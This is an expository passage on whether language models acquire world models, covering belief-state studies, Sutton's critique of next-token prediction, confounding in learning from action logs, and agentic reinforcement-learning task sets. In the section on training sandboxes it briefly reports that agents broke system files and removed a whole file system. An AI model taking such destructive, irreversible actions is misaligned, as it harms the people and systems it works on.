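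A belief state is distinct from a world model but closely connected to it, because correctly updating a belief after each token in effect requires using the source's transition probabilities. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks perform this update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, offers a partial account. It interprets attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, as moving information among the possible beliefs until the full pattern emerges.

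The 2024 study used tiny networks, trained on sources with three to five states and two or three kinds of token. A full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than any network's internal activity, so a language model would have to compress it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found one way that networks do this. They ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so no token showed that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes 10, and the trained network used about 10. When the processes did affect one another, networks still treated them as separate at first, which made them less accurate, and learned the connections gradually. These results make it more believable that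 a finite network could model a large world. They also suggest that links between parts of the world are among the last things a network learns. A software agent needs to know such links when, for example, an edit to the delivery rule can break the invoice page.

Much of what people write is a response to other people. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, imitated this with two simple automata, each responding to the other's outputs. A transformer trained on the joint record formed a separate belief about each automaton's state, and a linear regression could recover both beliefs almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one automaton, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief, though some other sources were harder to steer. They also prove that any record of two interleaved sequences can be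 described as two agents in a loop, so such a description is not evidence of real agents. The result is interesting because the network separated the two automata that actually produced the record.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models, which, unlike the networks above, were trained on the web. They gave these models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed so that the language models were unlikely to have seen them before. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, and implanting a different belief state shifted the predictions towards those that state implied.

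This is good evidence that pretraining on text gives a general ability to infer hidden states from new data. The models' predictions were less impressive than their internal activity. One of the larger models typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that looks at just the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that the models could predict well, and they leave open whether the information in the beliefs beyond the next-token probabilities affects any later predictions.

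Prediction requires a network to track more than most rewards do. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict tokens from a source with two hidden variables, both of which affected the tokens, and then gave the networks a reward that depended on only one. After further training on examples of good choices, the parts of the networks' belief about these variables that mattered for the next token were as easy to decode as before, but the networks' choices largely stopped depending on them. Only long training with constant pressure to shrink the parameters erased any distinctions, and those were ones that neither the reward nor the next token required. This supports the view that pretraining builds a broad stock of knowledge that later training mostly selects from.

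These experiments show that next-token loss trains networks to infer hidden causes when those causes are few and regular. In all of them, the hidden source is the entire world, so a model of the text is also a model of the world. That is not true of web text. In most of the experiments, the source also runs without anyone acting on it.

### Is predicting one token at a time myopic?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal even if its choices give no information about the environment's transition probabilities. Predicting the next token looks like a one-step goal repeated trillions of times, so by this proof language models seem not to need a world model.

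One reply accepts the comparison. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had told Patel that language models learn what a person did in a situation and not what happens when they act. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) answered that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning. He described it as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses and is rewarded according to how well it predicted. This is mathematically fair, since one can treat the log-probability of the actual token as a reward. But on its own the argument supports the objection, because the proof exempts one-token episodes.

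The way the loss scores predictions is a better defence. An agent with a one-step goal only has to rank its actions correctly, even if its probabilities are far off, but a predictor is penalised for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a log contains "restarted the server; the site is", and the site comes back 90% of the time. A predictor that gives that outcome a 2% probability has an average loss of about 3.5, against a minimum of about 0.33. Minimising the loss requires the probability itself, which the diagnostic goals revealed only indirectly, through an agent's choices.

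This defence works for text that reports results, but not for text that records only what people decided to do. If every engineer restarts the server first, a predictor can learn to write "restart" without learning how often restarting helps.

Another reply is that the next token often depends on what comes much later. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) makes this point about records of an agent's behaviour. An agent chooses its next step by thinking about where it will lead, so predicting that step requires either planning ahead or having stored the answers that planning would give. In a programmer's log, for example, the first edit may make sense only in view of the fifth. The reply is right about the text being predicted, but the possibility of memorization weakens it considerably, because a network that has memorized enough first edits doesn't need to look ahead.

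Training can push a transformer to prepare for later tokens, because later positions in a text use the computation done at earlier ones. An error at position 50 can therefore change how the network learns to process position 10. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", where a network computes something now only because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", where the features that help with the next token happen to help later as well. Small models like GPT-2 performed only slightly worse when training prevented later errors from shaping earlier computation, which suggests breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared different kinds of training data. Models that learned to find paths computed a lot about later tokens before writing the next one, while in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, such information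 faded steadily with distance. How far a network looks ahead seems to depend on whether doing so helps it predict its training data.

Even then, it may fail to learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attributes this to teacher forcing, the practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens during training instead of its own. For example, a model might be trained to write out the route through a maze with many long corridors. In training, it sees the correct first turn and can get every later step right by continuing along the corridor. Only the first turn requires knowing which corridor leads to the exit, and the model learns nothing about that from the easy steps. It could therefore have a low average loss but still choose the wrong corridor when it has to write the route alone.

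A language model may compute things that help it predict later tokens, but pretraining doesn't reward it for the later effects of what it writes. The next token comes from the document whatever the model predicts, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the text that follows, and the model gets no credit for writing something that makes a later goal easier to reach. Patel concedes that developers do not specifically train language models to predict how their own actions will affect the world. His claim holds better for what pretraining makes possible afterwards. He estimates that reinforcement learning on final results yields roughly one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Nobody knows how to train a model from scratch on so little feedback to solve olympiad problems or write whole applications, but a pretrained model already gets some attempts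 right.

### Stating a goal and reaching it

The theorem about goals requires a system that takes a goal as input and succeeds at it nearly as often as possible. GPT-2 could take summarizing a news article as a goal, but it had almost no competence at it. Radford and colleagues prompted the model by adding "TL;DR:", the usual label for a summary on web forums, after each article. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human ones, compared with 15.0 without the label, so the label clearly changed what the model was doing. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

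Better prediction closes much of this gap, but a perfect predictor of text performs only as well as the text it predicts. Suppose that people who post fixes for a kind of bug get them right 60% of the time, while the best possible agent would manage 90%. A perfect predictor that writes fixes as people do also succeeds 60% of the time. That is two thirds as often as the best agent, so its failure rate δ is one third. The theorem's limit on the error can still be useful at that rate when goals are long. But if the goal is to make twenty such fixes in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, the predictor's chance of success relative to the best agent's is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. The failure rate is then 0.9997, and the limit on the error is far above 1. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate only when failures don't compound with each step.

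A predictor can do better than its sources. Wrong fixes probably vary more than right ones, so always writing the most probable fix should succeed more often than copying people's habits. A prompt can also describe an expert author, as in Sutskever's suggestion of asking what a person with great insight would do. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. This is plausible for questions that experts have often answered in writing. It is much less certain for the diagnostic goals, since hardly anyone has written about how to make sure that at most seven of ten deployments succeed. A base model might predict the result of each deployment accurately and still choose the wrong button, because pretraining never required it to turn those predictions into a choice.

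## The view that predicting text is not pursuing goals

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the difference between predicting and choosing is more fundamental than a lack of practice. When he argued this with Patel in September 2025, Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton answered that a goal has to concern changing the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so he considers a system without goals to have behavior but no intelligence.

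Sutton also argued that there is no right thing to say without a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs about what to do. A language model in conversation receives no feedback on whether what it said was right. Patel had proposed that pretraining supplies useful prior knowledge for later training to build on. Sutton disagreed because prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and he saw nothing in a language model's set-up that anyone could use to check that guess.

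Sutton also denied that these systems have a world model. He argued that people have models of the world, but a system that mimics people can predict what a person would say without being able to predict what will happen. He wants a "transition model", a belief about what will happen if you do something, learned by acting and seeing the results. This is close to the narrow sense of "world model" in the theorems, though Sutton has bigger questions in mind than the next state of a machine. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports a talk in Shanghai where Sutton gave the example of whether taking a certain job would make you happy.

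Patel objected that a model can be asked to predict how a user will reply. Sutton said that its answer is not a prediction in the sense that matters, because nothing in the model changes if the user replies differently. Patel then pointed to models that abandon a failing approach halfway through a problem and start again, and to next-token training, which adjusts the network whenever its prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should output, so it is the model's own action rather than the world's response.

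That last reply is only partly right. In pretraining, a model also has to predict the world's responses, such as the other person's answer in a conversation or the test output in a debugging log. Sutton's description better fits instruction tuning, where only the model's own response counts. Developers can also deliberately train a model on the world's responses, and Zhu expects this to improve its predictions of consequences. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained only to predict what an environment, such as a search engine, will return after an agent's action. The model reasons in writing before each prediction and sometimes corrects its mistakes, such as giving a program's reply the wrong format. Next-token prediction can therefore cover what happens as well as what people say, though the objection still holds in that somebody else chose the actions.

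Sutton made an exception for mathematics. When Patel mentioned that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought this very different from dealing with the physical world, because the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, whereas those of actions have to be learned. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he groups games with mathematics, since the rules fix what each move leads to. The exception may be larger than he intends, because the web shop's code also has exact rules. A software agent can run the code to see what an edit does, though this won't show how customers will respond.

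The two also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but regards imitation as a thin layer over trial and error, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding a human. In a follow-up essay, Patel concluded that the gaps Sutton identified are real and will shape what developers add to language models, but don't doom the models.

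### Human data and its ceiling

Sutton had made a more moderate case earlier that year with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) grants that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but says that imitation probably won't take a system further. A system that learned to reason from the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. They argue that a system that can't do this becomes an echo chamber for what people already believe. By the standard of the theorem about goals, it would also have a high failure rate wherever people fall far short of the best possible agent.

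Silver and Sutton make the same criticism of human feedback. An expert who picks the better of two cake recipes does so before anyone has baked either one, so the system never learns of a recipe that is better than the expert expects. If someone instead eats the cake and says whether it was good, the reward is "grounded", meaning that it measures a consequence. They suggest that a user's request could select the reward, which would let an agent serve many goals. "Improve my fitness" might become a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. Their leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This example also comes from mathematics, where consequences are easiest to check.

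In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows in advance is therefore a rough approximation that it will have to correct on the spot. Sutton considers artificial training data a big mistake because a program that generates it describes a small world. He also objects that a language model's weights never change once people are using it.

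The disagreement is narrower than it sounded in 2025. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can pretrain as much as they like, but that it is a mistake to stop the learning afterwards. Sutton called language models an amazing breakthrough in perhaps a quarter of intelligence. 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports that Sutton is disappointed by the years spent on human data but encouraged that the arrival of agents has made it possible to return to learning from experience.

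Fixed weights don't count against a system under the theorems. A goal-conditioned policy receives the whole history, so it can respond to what has just happened without changing its weights, and the theorem about shifts rules out retraining. Learning from other people's actions would count against a language model if it gave the model wrong expectations about its own actions.

### When reading about an action misleads

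Suppose half of the web shop's outages happen because the server has crashed and half because the cache, a store of ready-made pages, is corrupt. A dashboard shows the engineers which it is. After a crash, they restart the server 90% of the time and clear the cache 10% of the time. When the cache is corrupt, they do the reverse. A restart brings the site back 80% of the time after a crash, but only 10% of the time when the cache is corrupt. The engineers log what they did and whether it worked, but not what the dashboard showed.

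Restarting looks effective in this log because 90% of restarts follow a crash. The site comes back after 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of restarts, and a perfect predictor of the log learns this number. If the model takes the engineers' place without access to the dashboard, its decision to restart has no connection with what went wrong. The chance of a crash is then still 0.5, so a restart works 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the time. The 73% comes from observing restarts and the 45% from intervening. Statisticians call the hidden fault a confounder because it influences both the choice of action and the result.

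If the restart fails, the error affects the next choice as well. In the log, a crash is still the more likely explanation after one failed restart, with a probability of 0.18/0.27, or two thirds, because the engineer had presumably looked at the dashboard before restarting. A model that treats its own restart as the same evidence of a crash will restart again with a probability of 63%, assuming that engineers go only by the dashboard each time. It should ignore its own choice and update only on the failure. The probability of a crash would then be 0.10/0.55, or 18%, and the model would restart again only 25% of the time.

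In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a delusion, in which a model mistakes its own action for evidence about the world. They simulated it with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knew the best machine played it in 60% of rounds, and a model of the expert's play then had to choose machines without that information. When the model treated its own plays as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those two, it played the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. All three runs ended mostly on the best machine when the model disregarded its own plays.

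More data doesn't help, because 73% is the actual frequency in the log. Pinsker's inequality still limits the error in predicting logs that engineers write, but not the error in logs that the model writes itself. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires an expert who knows the hidden cause. After the model acts, the expert shows what they would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations can't supply this feedback. If the model clears the cache where the engineer restarted the server, the log doesn't show what would have followed.

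The same problem affects attempts to give a base model a goal by stating the desired result in advance. On the web, a title such as "Solved: site back up in two minutes" usually introduces an account of a minor fault. A good predictor that reads this title will therefore suggest a fix for a minor fault, whatever is wrong with the site. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so treating the goal as an observed fact gives the model false information about the situation. A base model can accept a stated goal, as the theorem about goals requires, and still respond to it wrongly.

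The size of this error depends on what the record leaves out. If the log included the dashboard reading, the engineers' choices would add no information about the fault, and observing and intervening would give the same probabilities. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many domains for this reason. The theorem about goals assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Under that assumption, a complete log would yield the true transition probabilities no matter who chose the actions. Ordinary text is rarely so complete, because people tend to write down what they did and leave out much of what they saw before acting.

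Language models seem to treat their own words as evidence. In a grid task, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's written reasoning and added a sentence claiming that, on a second look, its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, the added sentence changed its preference every time. Even at 95% or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. The experiment didn't test for confounding, and trusting one's previous sentence is often sensible. But a model so easily redirected by one sentence in its own voice might also treat its own actions as stronger evidence than they are.

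A record of an agent's behavior can also lack information about courses of action the agent never took. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of an environment, which has to be right for any course of action, from a model of how a particular agent and environment behave together. In their example, an agent gets noisy readings of a hidden bit, and at each step either keeps the bit or resets it by a coin toss. Each step that keeps the bit adds another reading, so a model that covers arbitrarily long runs of such steps has to distinguish infinitely many degrees of certainty. But this agent never keeps the bit more than twice in a row. A predictor with a finite number of states could therefore predict the agent's record perfectly and have no basis for predicting what happens after the bit is kept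 ten times in a row.

The web is much less limited, because it records millions of people doing different things. But competent engineers avoid certain actions, so a model trained on their logs will have little data on what those actions lead to.

### Experiments that other people ran

The case against learning from text is weaker when the text describes experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that the data in a scientific paper remain experimental even for a reader who didn't write it. The same is true when a language model learns from a description of debugging. They asked whether a system could learn to experiment purely from records of experiments, and then do so in a situation the records never covered.

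Their simplest test used artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and random causal links between them. An expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned only by copying the expert's recorded actions. In every training world, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the hardest test worlds, changing D was the best way to raise E, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules or correlations. In a version with ten variables, the network also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including sets of five it had never seen together.

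These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues. The engineers in the web shop example know something that their log of restarts omits. The expert in Lampinen's worlds learns everything from experiments that appear in the record, so the network has access to every reason for the expert's later choices. The web contains both kinds of text. A long bug report in which an engineer tries several remedies and explains why helps a network learn what actions do, while "restarted it, works now" can lead it to make the mistake described above.

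Explanations can help even when the record is ambiguous. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer varied together.

Lampinen and colleagues tried a similar task on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments, and the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. The model could then handle a new case where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. All these worlds were small, with few possible experiments and no causal loops. Lampinen and colleagues also expect training on a system's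 own actions to give more robust strategies. Still, the results clearly contradict the idea that passive learning can only reproduce causal links already in the data.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives a rival account. It starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that without further assumptions, observations can't settle what an intervention would do. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, but those figures alone don't show whether chocolate helps or wealth explains both. Text can supply the missing information because it states causal facts directly. A system could infer from measurements in many places that altitude lowers temperature, or it could learn this from a sentence on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models do the second, in which case they would repeat causal claims like parrots, false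 ones as readily as true ones. They also found that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

The theorems concern only a system's decisions, so it doesn't matter where the system got its causal facts. Zečević and colleagues' definition is similar: a system is causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact about an intervention, however it got that fact. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts from much the same premise. Scientific text reflects real causes because its writers understood them, so *ACE* uses a language model to propose experiments. Sutton's remark that language models mimic people who have world models could describe this method. The parrot argument is stronger where nobody has written down the answer, because a system then has to find it out for itself, as Lampinen's networks did.

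### Which changes text can teach

The theorem about shifts requires good decisions under interventions on every variable that affects the outcome. Text covers some of these interventions well. The web shop's ordinary records couldn't show whether sales slow the site or slowness prompts the sales. But a post from a similar shop whose site became faster when it stopped its sales for a month would support the first explanation, as would general accounts of servers slowing under heavy traffic. People write a great deal about deliberate changes and their results, in reports of clinical trials, software release notes and studies of new laws. They also describe similar systems in different countries and decades, which gives a reader some idea of what stays the same when conditions change.

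However, the theorem requires numbers as well as the directions of effects. To decide whether extra servers are worth renting, the shop's agent has to know whether the chance of a slow day is above 40%. It can't work that out just from knowing that crowds slow websites, because the answer depends on the shop's own code and customers, and probably nobody has published the figure. The big world hypothesis is most convincing here. A model trained only on text would probably be good on widely described systems, give rough sizes for many effects, and have gaps where the relevant details are local or nobody has tried the change.

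Documents written before a model existed cannot describe the effects of its behaviour, such as how customers react to its replies or what happens to a project after thousands of its edits. Accounts of earlier models are useful only to the extent that the new model behaves like them.

A model that has learned how to experiment could fill some of these gaps while it works. This is valuable, but the theorem about shifts assumes that the agent learns which intervention is in force and then makes a single decision, with no trial beforehand. If the owner bans sales and the agent has to go a few days without extra servers to see whether the site slows down, any losses on those days count as regret. Some changes can't be tried first because they can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the customer database.

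## The view that post-training supplies the missing goals

Someone can accept every objection to pretraining and still expect the finished system to meet the theorems' conditions. Sutton complained that a next-token predictor has no goal in the world, doesn't influence what comes next and gets no feedback on what it says. Agentic reinforcement learning supplies all three, since the request sets the goal, the model's commands change the files it reads next, and a test checks whether it succeeded. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the developer Moonshot AI describes this as a shift from "static imitation learning" towards models that learn by interacting.

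Acting also corrects the error that came from reading the web shop's log. Restarts worked 73% of the time for engineers who had seen the dashboard. If a model practises on the same outages without a dashboard, its restarts will work 45% of the time, and its rewards will reflect that figure.

### Instruction tuning, from dozens of tasks to thousands

Two years after GPT-2, researchers could easily train one system on many language tasks by rewriting existing research datasets as instructions. Google's FLAN (2021) did this with 62 datasets and about ten wordings for each. T0, which the BigScience collaboration released the same year, drew on a public pool of some 2,000 wordings for 177 datasets. By late 2022, Google's Flan collection had combined several such sets, for a total of 1,836 tasks.

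These collections taught models to treat a stated goal as an input. Some of FLAN's templates reversed a task, so that the model had to judge whether a film review was favourable under one template and write a favourable review under another. A model that ignored the instruction could not do both. But each goal ends with a single reply, and no environment responds to it. If a reply counts as one action, these goals are myopic, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can succeed at any number of myopic goals without a world model.

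### What laboratories now train on

Each task in agentic training combines a request, an environment to act in and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the examples of a code repository with a failing test, a copy of a holiday-rental website and a copy of a spreadsheet program.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a breakdown of its agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

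| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Where the agent acts | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Whether the answer is correct |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Copies of GitHub projects | Whether the project's tests pass |
| Problems solved by writing code | 5,908 | A notebook that runs code | Whether the answer is correct |
| General tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments | A program that checks the result |

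Software made most of these roughly 85,000 tasks. For the repair tasks, DeepSeek collected problem reports from GitHub and the fixes that programmers had accepted. An agent then installed each project, and DeepSeek kept it only if the accepted fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. For the general tasks, an agent filled a database, wrote tools for querying it, and proposed a simple task. It also wrote one program to solve the task and another to check the solution, then made the task harder in stages. One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and a restaurant budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A program can check such a plan quickly, even though finding one takes a long search.

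Cost is one reason for this automation. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so buying 85,000 would cost $17 million to $170 million.

Later collections are larger or more varied. Xiaomi reports 90,000 software tasks in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), it added thousands of simulated workplaces, website and slide design, and security tasks in which the agent must trigger a particular known bug. To train *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek needed millions of sandboxes (isolated copies of a computer system) at once. It also trained the model to write its own training tasks, rewarding it for tasks that were difficult and free of errors.

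DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for that last model, and it credits essentially all the improvement to better data and environments. *AutoGym* (2026) likewise identifies the supply of environments, rather than the algorithm, as the bottleneck. This supports the idea that the improvement comes from the tasks. But DeepSeek increased the number of tasks, their diversity and the quality of checking together, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

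### One training step on one task

Suppose the web shop's delivery bug becomes a training task. In Xiaomi's set-up for *MiMo-V2.6*, one step uses 1,568 tasks, and the model attempts each task 16 times in separate sandboxes, for about 25,000 attempts in total. A typical attempt runs to between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass all the tests and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. In DeepSeek's method, each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, here 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If a successful attempt includes both a pointless look at the wrong file and the decisive edit, the update reinforces both equally. But useful steps occur more often in successes than in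 failures, so they become more likely over many attempts.

If every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, and Xiaomi drops the group. This happens often with hard tasks, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Xiaomi also uses a second grader that compares the attempts within a group, so a cleaner fix can score higher than a clumsy one that passes the same tests.

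The model reads the test output during an attempt, but the update normally changes only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote. This kind of training therefore never directly trains it to predict a test result. If the model learns that editing the delivery rule breaks the invoice page, it learns this because knowing it leads to better edits. The theorems are a general form of the same inference, from success at goals to knowledge of what actions do.

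### Which of the theorems' conditions the step rewards

A training step rewards the model for following the stated goal only if ignoring that goal would lower the score. Barber and Denain report that a coding environment often holds a single task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may hold hundreds. DeepSeek averages 2.4 general tasks per environment. If the only task in the shop's repository is to repair the delivery rule, a model that fixes whatever looks broken will score as well as one that reads the owner's message.

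The theorem about goals requires competence at many goals in one environment, and its proof used about 100,000 of them for a toy environment with 20 states. Laboratories instead train on a few goals in each of many environments, so the gap is bigger than the task counts suggest. A defender could reply that all these repositories share programming languages, an operating system and tools such as Git, which makes them parts of one large environment. This reply is convincing for knowledge that every project uses, such as how a test runner behaves, but weaker for the link between the shop's delivery rule and its invoice page, which exists in only one repository.

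Goal depth counts the sub-goals in the stated goal, not the commands needed to reach it. The goal of an ordinary bug fix, "eventually all the tests pass", is one sub-goal even if it takes 200 commands. Theorem 1 gives no information at depth 1. Theorem 2, which proves that myopic agents need no world model, doesn't apply either, because it covers only goals settled by the very next state. Long repairs seem likely to require foresight, but neither theorem proves it. A task with ordered stages, such as backing up a database, then changing its format, then switching the site over, would have a depth greater than 1 if the grader checked each stage in order.

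The theorem also compares the agent with the best possible agent, whereas the training step compares the model's attempts with one another, so training improves the model only while some attempts do better than others. If developers retire a task at a 70% success rate when a perfect agent would always succeed, the failure rate δ on that task may stay at 0.3. During *MiMo-V2.6*'s reinforcement learning, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. If every problem in the test has a solution, the model's average failure rate fell from about 42% to 27%. This is progress towards the theorem's condition, but on repairs rather than diagnostic goals.

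Training sandboxes satisfy the requirement of a fixed environment better than most workplaces do. Xiaomi resets its simulated offices to the same starting state for every attempt and keeps their data local, so an outside service can't change halfway through. But sandboxes don't satisfy the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. DeepSeek's agents have broken system files and even removed the whole file system. DeepSeek counts a crashed environment as a failed attempt, which discourages actions that can't be undone. The agent also doesn't see the whole state, since it knows only the files it has opened.

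Interventions get the least attention. The closest thing to one is varying the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to its tools. Xiaomi trains with many small harnesses that differ in their tools and in how they manage earlier text, because a model trained in one harness may learn strategies that work only there. Changing the harness is a distributional shift, and the model can read its instructions to see which tools it now has, much as the theorem about shifts assumes. But the change affects how the agent interacts with the shop, not the causal relations inside it. Such training doesn't include anything like banning sales and asking whether the site will still be slow.

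### Partial world models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest formal link between language models and these theorems. The paper, which Richens co-authored, addresses two of the earlier theorem's least realistic features. The agent no longer has to do well at every goal, and the resulting model covers only some of its actions.

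Their example is a robot arm above a table of coloured blocks. The agent chooses among abstract actions, which are ready-made routines such as picking up the orange block and putting it at a given position, rather than setting joint angles. An intent describes what is supposed to happen when a routine runs from a given state. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the sequences of states and actions that should follow. The intent is satisfied to degree ζ if its distance from what actually happens is at most ζ.

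An affordance is a pair of a state and an abstract action for which this holds. When the gripper is next to a block, "pick up the block" is an affordance because running the routine leaves the block in the gripper. It is not an affordance when the gripper is across the room, because the same routine closes the gripper on empty air.

Khetarpal and colleagues call an intent task-agnostic if it depends only on the robot's body and what is in front of it. For example, the arm can lift an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. Task-specific intents, such as stacking the red block on the blue one, make sense only for certain jobs. The theorem uses "distribution-robust" affordances, which hold with high probability across the whole task distribution.

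The theorem allows the agent's chance of achieving a goal to fall short of the best possible chance by up to ζ. (This is a difference between two probabilities, whereas the failure rate δ is a fraction.) On some goals the agent may do worse than that, and v is the chance that this happens on any given goal. (The paper calls this chance δ.) If the policy doesn't choose at random, and the agent can get from any state to any other, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P for the afforded actions. The estimate satisfies

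chance that |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε is at most ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(v(1 − v)).

In the proof, n is the number of times that a diagnostic goal has the agent repeat the action, so the goal depth is 2n + 1. If n is 100, the shortfall ζ is 0.1, and the agent has a 5% chance of exceeding that shortfall, then φ is about 0.055 and ρ is about 0.44. With an extra margin ε of 0.05, the probability that the estimate is off by more than 0.105 is at most 2.8%. The proof bounds overestimates and underestimates separately, so a cautious reader would double this probability. If the agent exceeds the shortfall on 30% of goals, the same margin and confidence require about 1,400 repetitions. At 50%, ρ is 1 and the formula gives no useful bound.

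The proof uses the same bets as before. An agent that always bets sensibly on the web shop's deployments presses red for small values of k and green from k = 7 upwards. An agent with occasional lapses might also press green at k = 2. The observer therefore looks for the switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers, which is still 7. Only a run of mistakes near the true switching point would move the estimate far.

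This works because Khetarpal and colleagues assume that the agent's lapses on different goals are independent, which is doubtful for a trained model. A model that has never learned how deployments behave will probably make bad bets for many values of k at once, and asking it more questions about deployments won't correct the estimate. Their theorem therefore fits a model with scattered lapses better than one that lacks knowledge of whole areas.

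The abstract refers to intents expressed in language, but the proof uses only formal goals like those of Richens and colleagues. To apply the proof to a language model, someone would still have to show that the model succeeds often enough when given such goals in words.

A second theorem shows why a partial model can be better for planning than a full one. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions. With 40 actions to choose from at each step, random search needs about 100 million tries on average. If the agent considers only 4 afforded actions, it needs about 1,000. But if those 4 leave out a required action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability. For a five-step task, their method of adjusting this probability takes at most about 35 times as many tries as the best setting.

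A simulation tested the idea with the instruction to move the blocks close together. A pretrained language model served as the world model, predicting the next state from a description of the table and an action. In the full version, the search could consider any action. In the partial version, the language model first listed the afforded actions, using handwritten rules such as "a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it."

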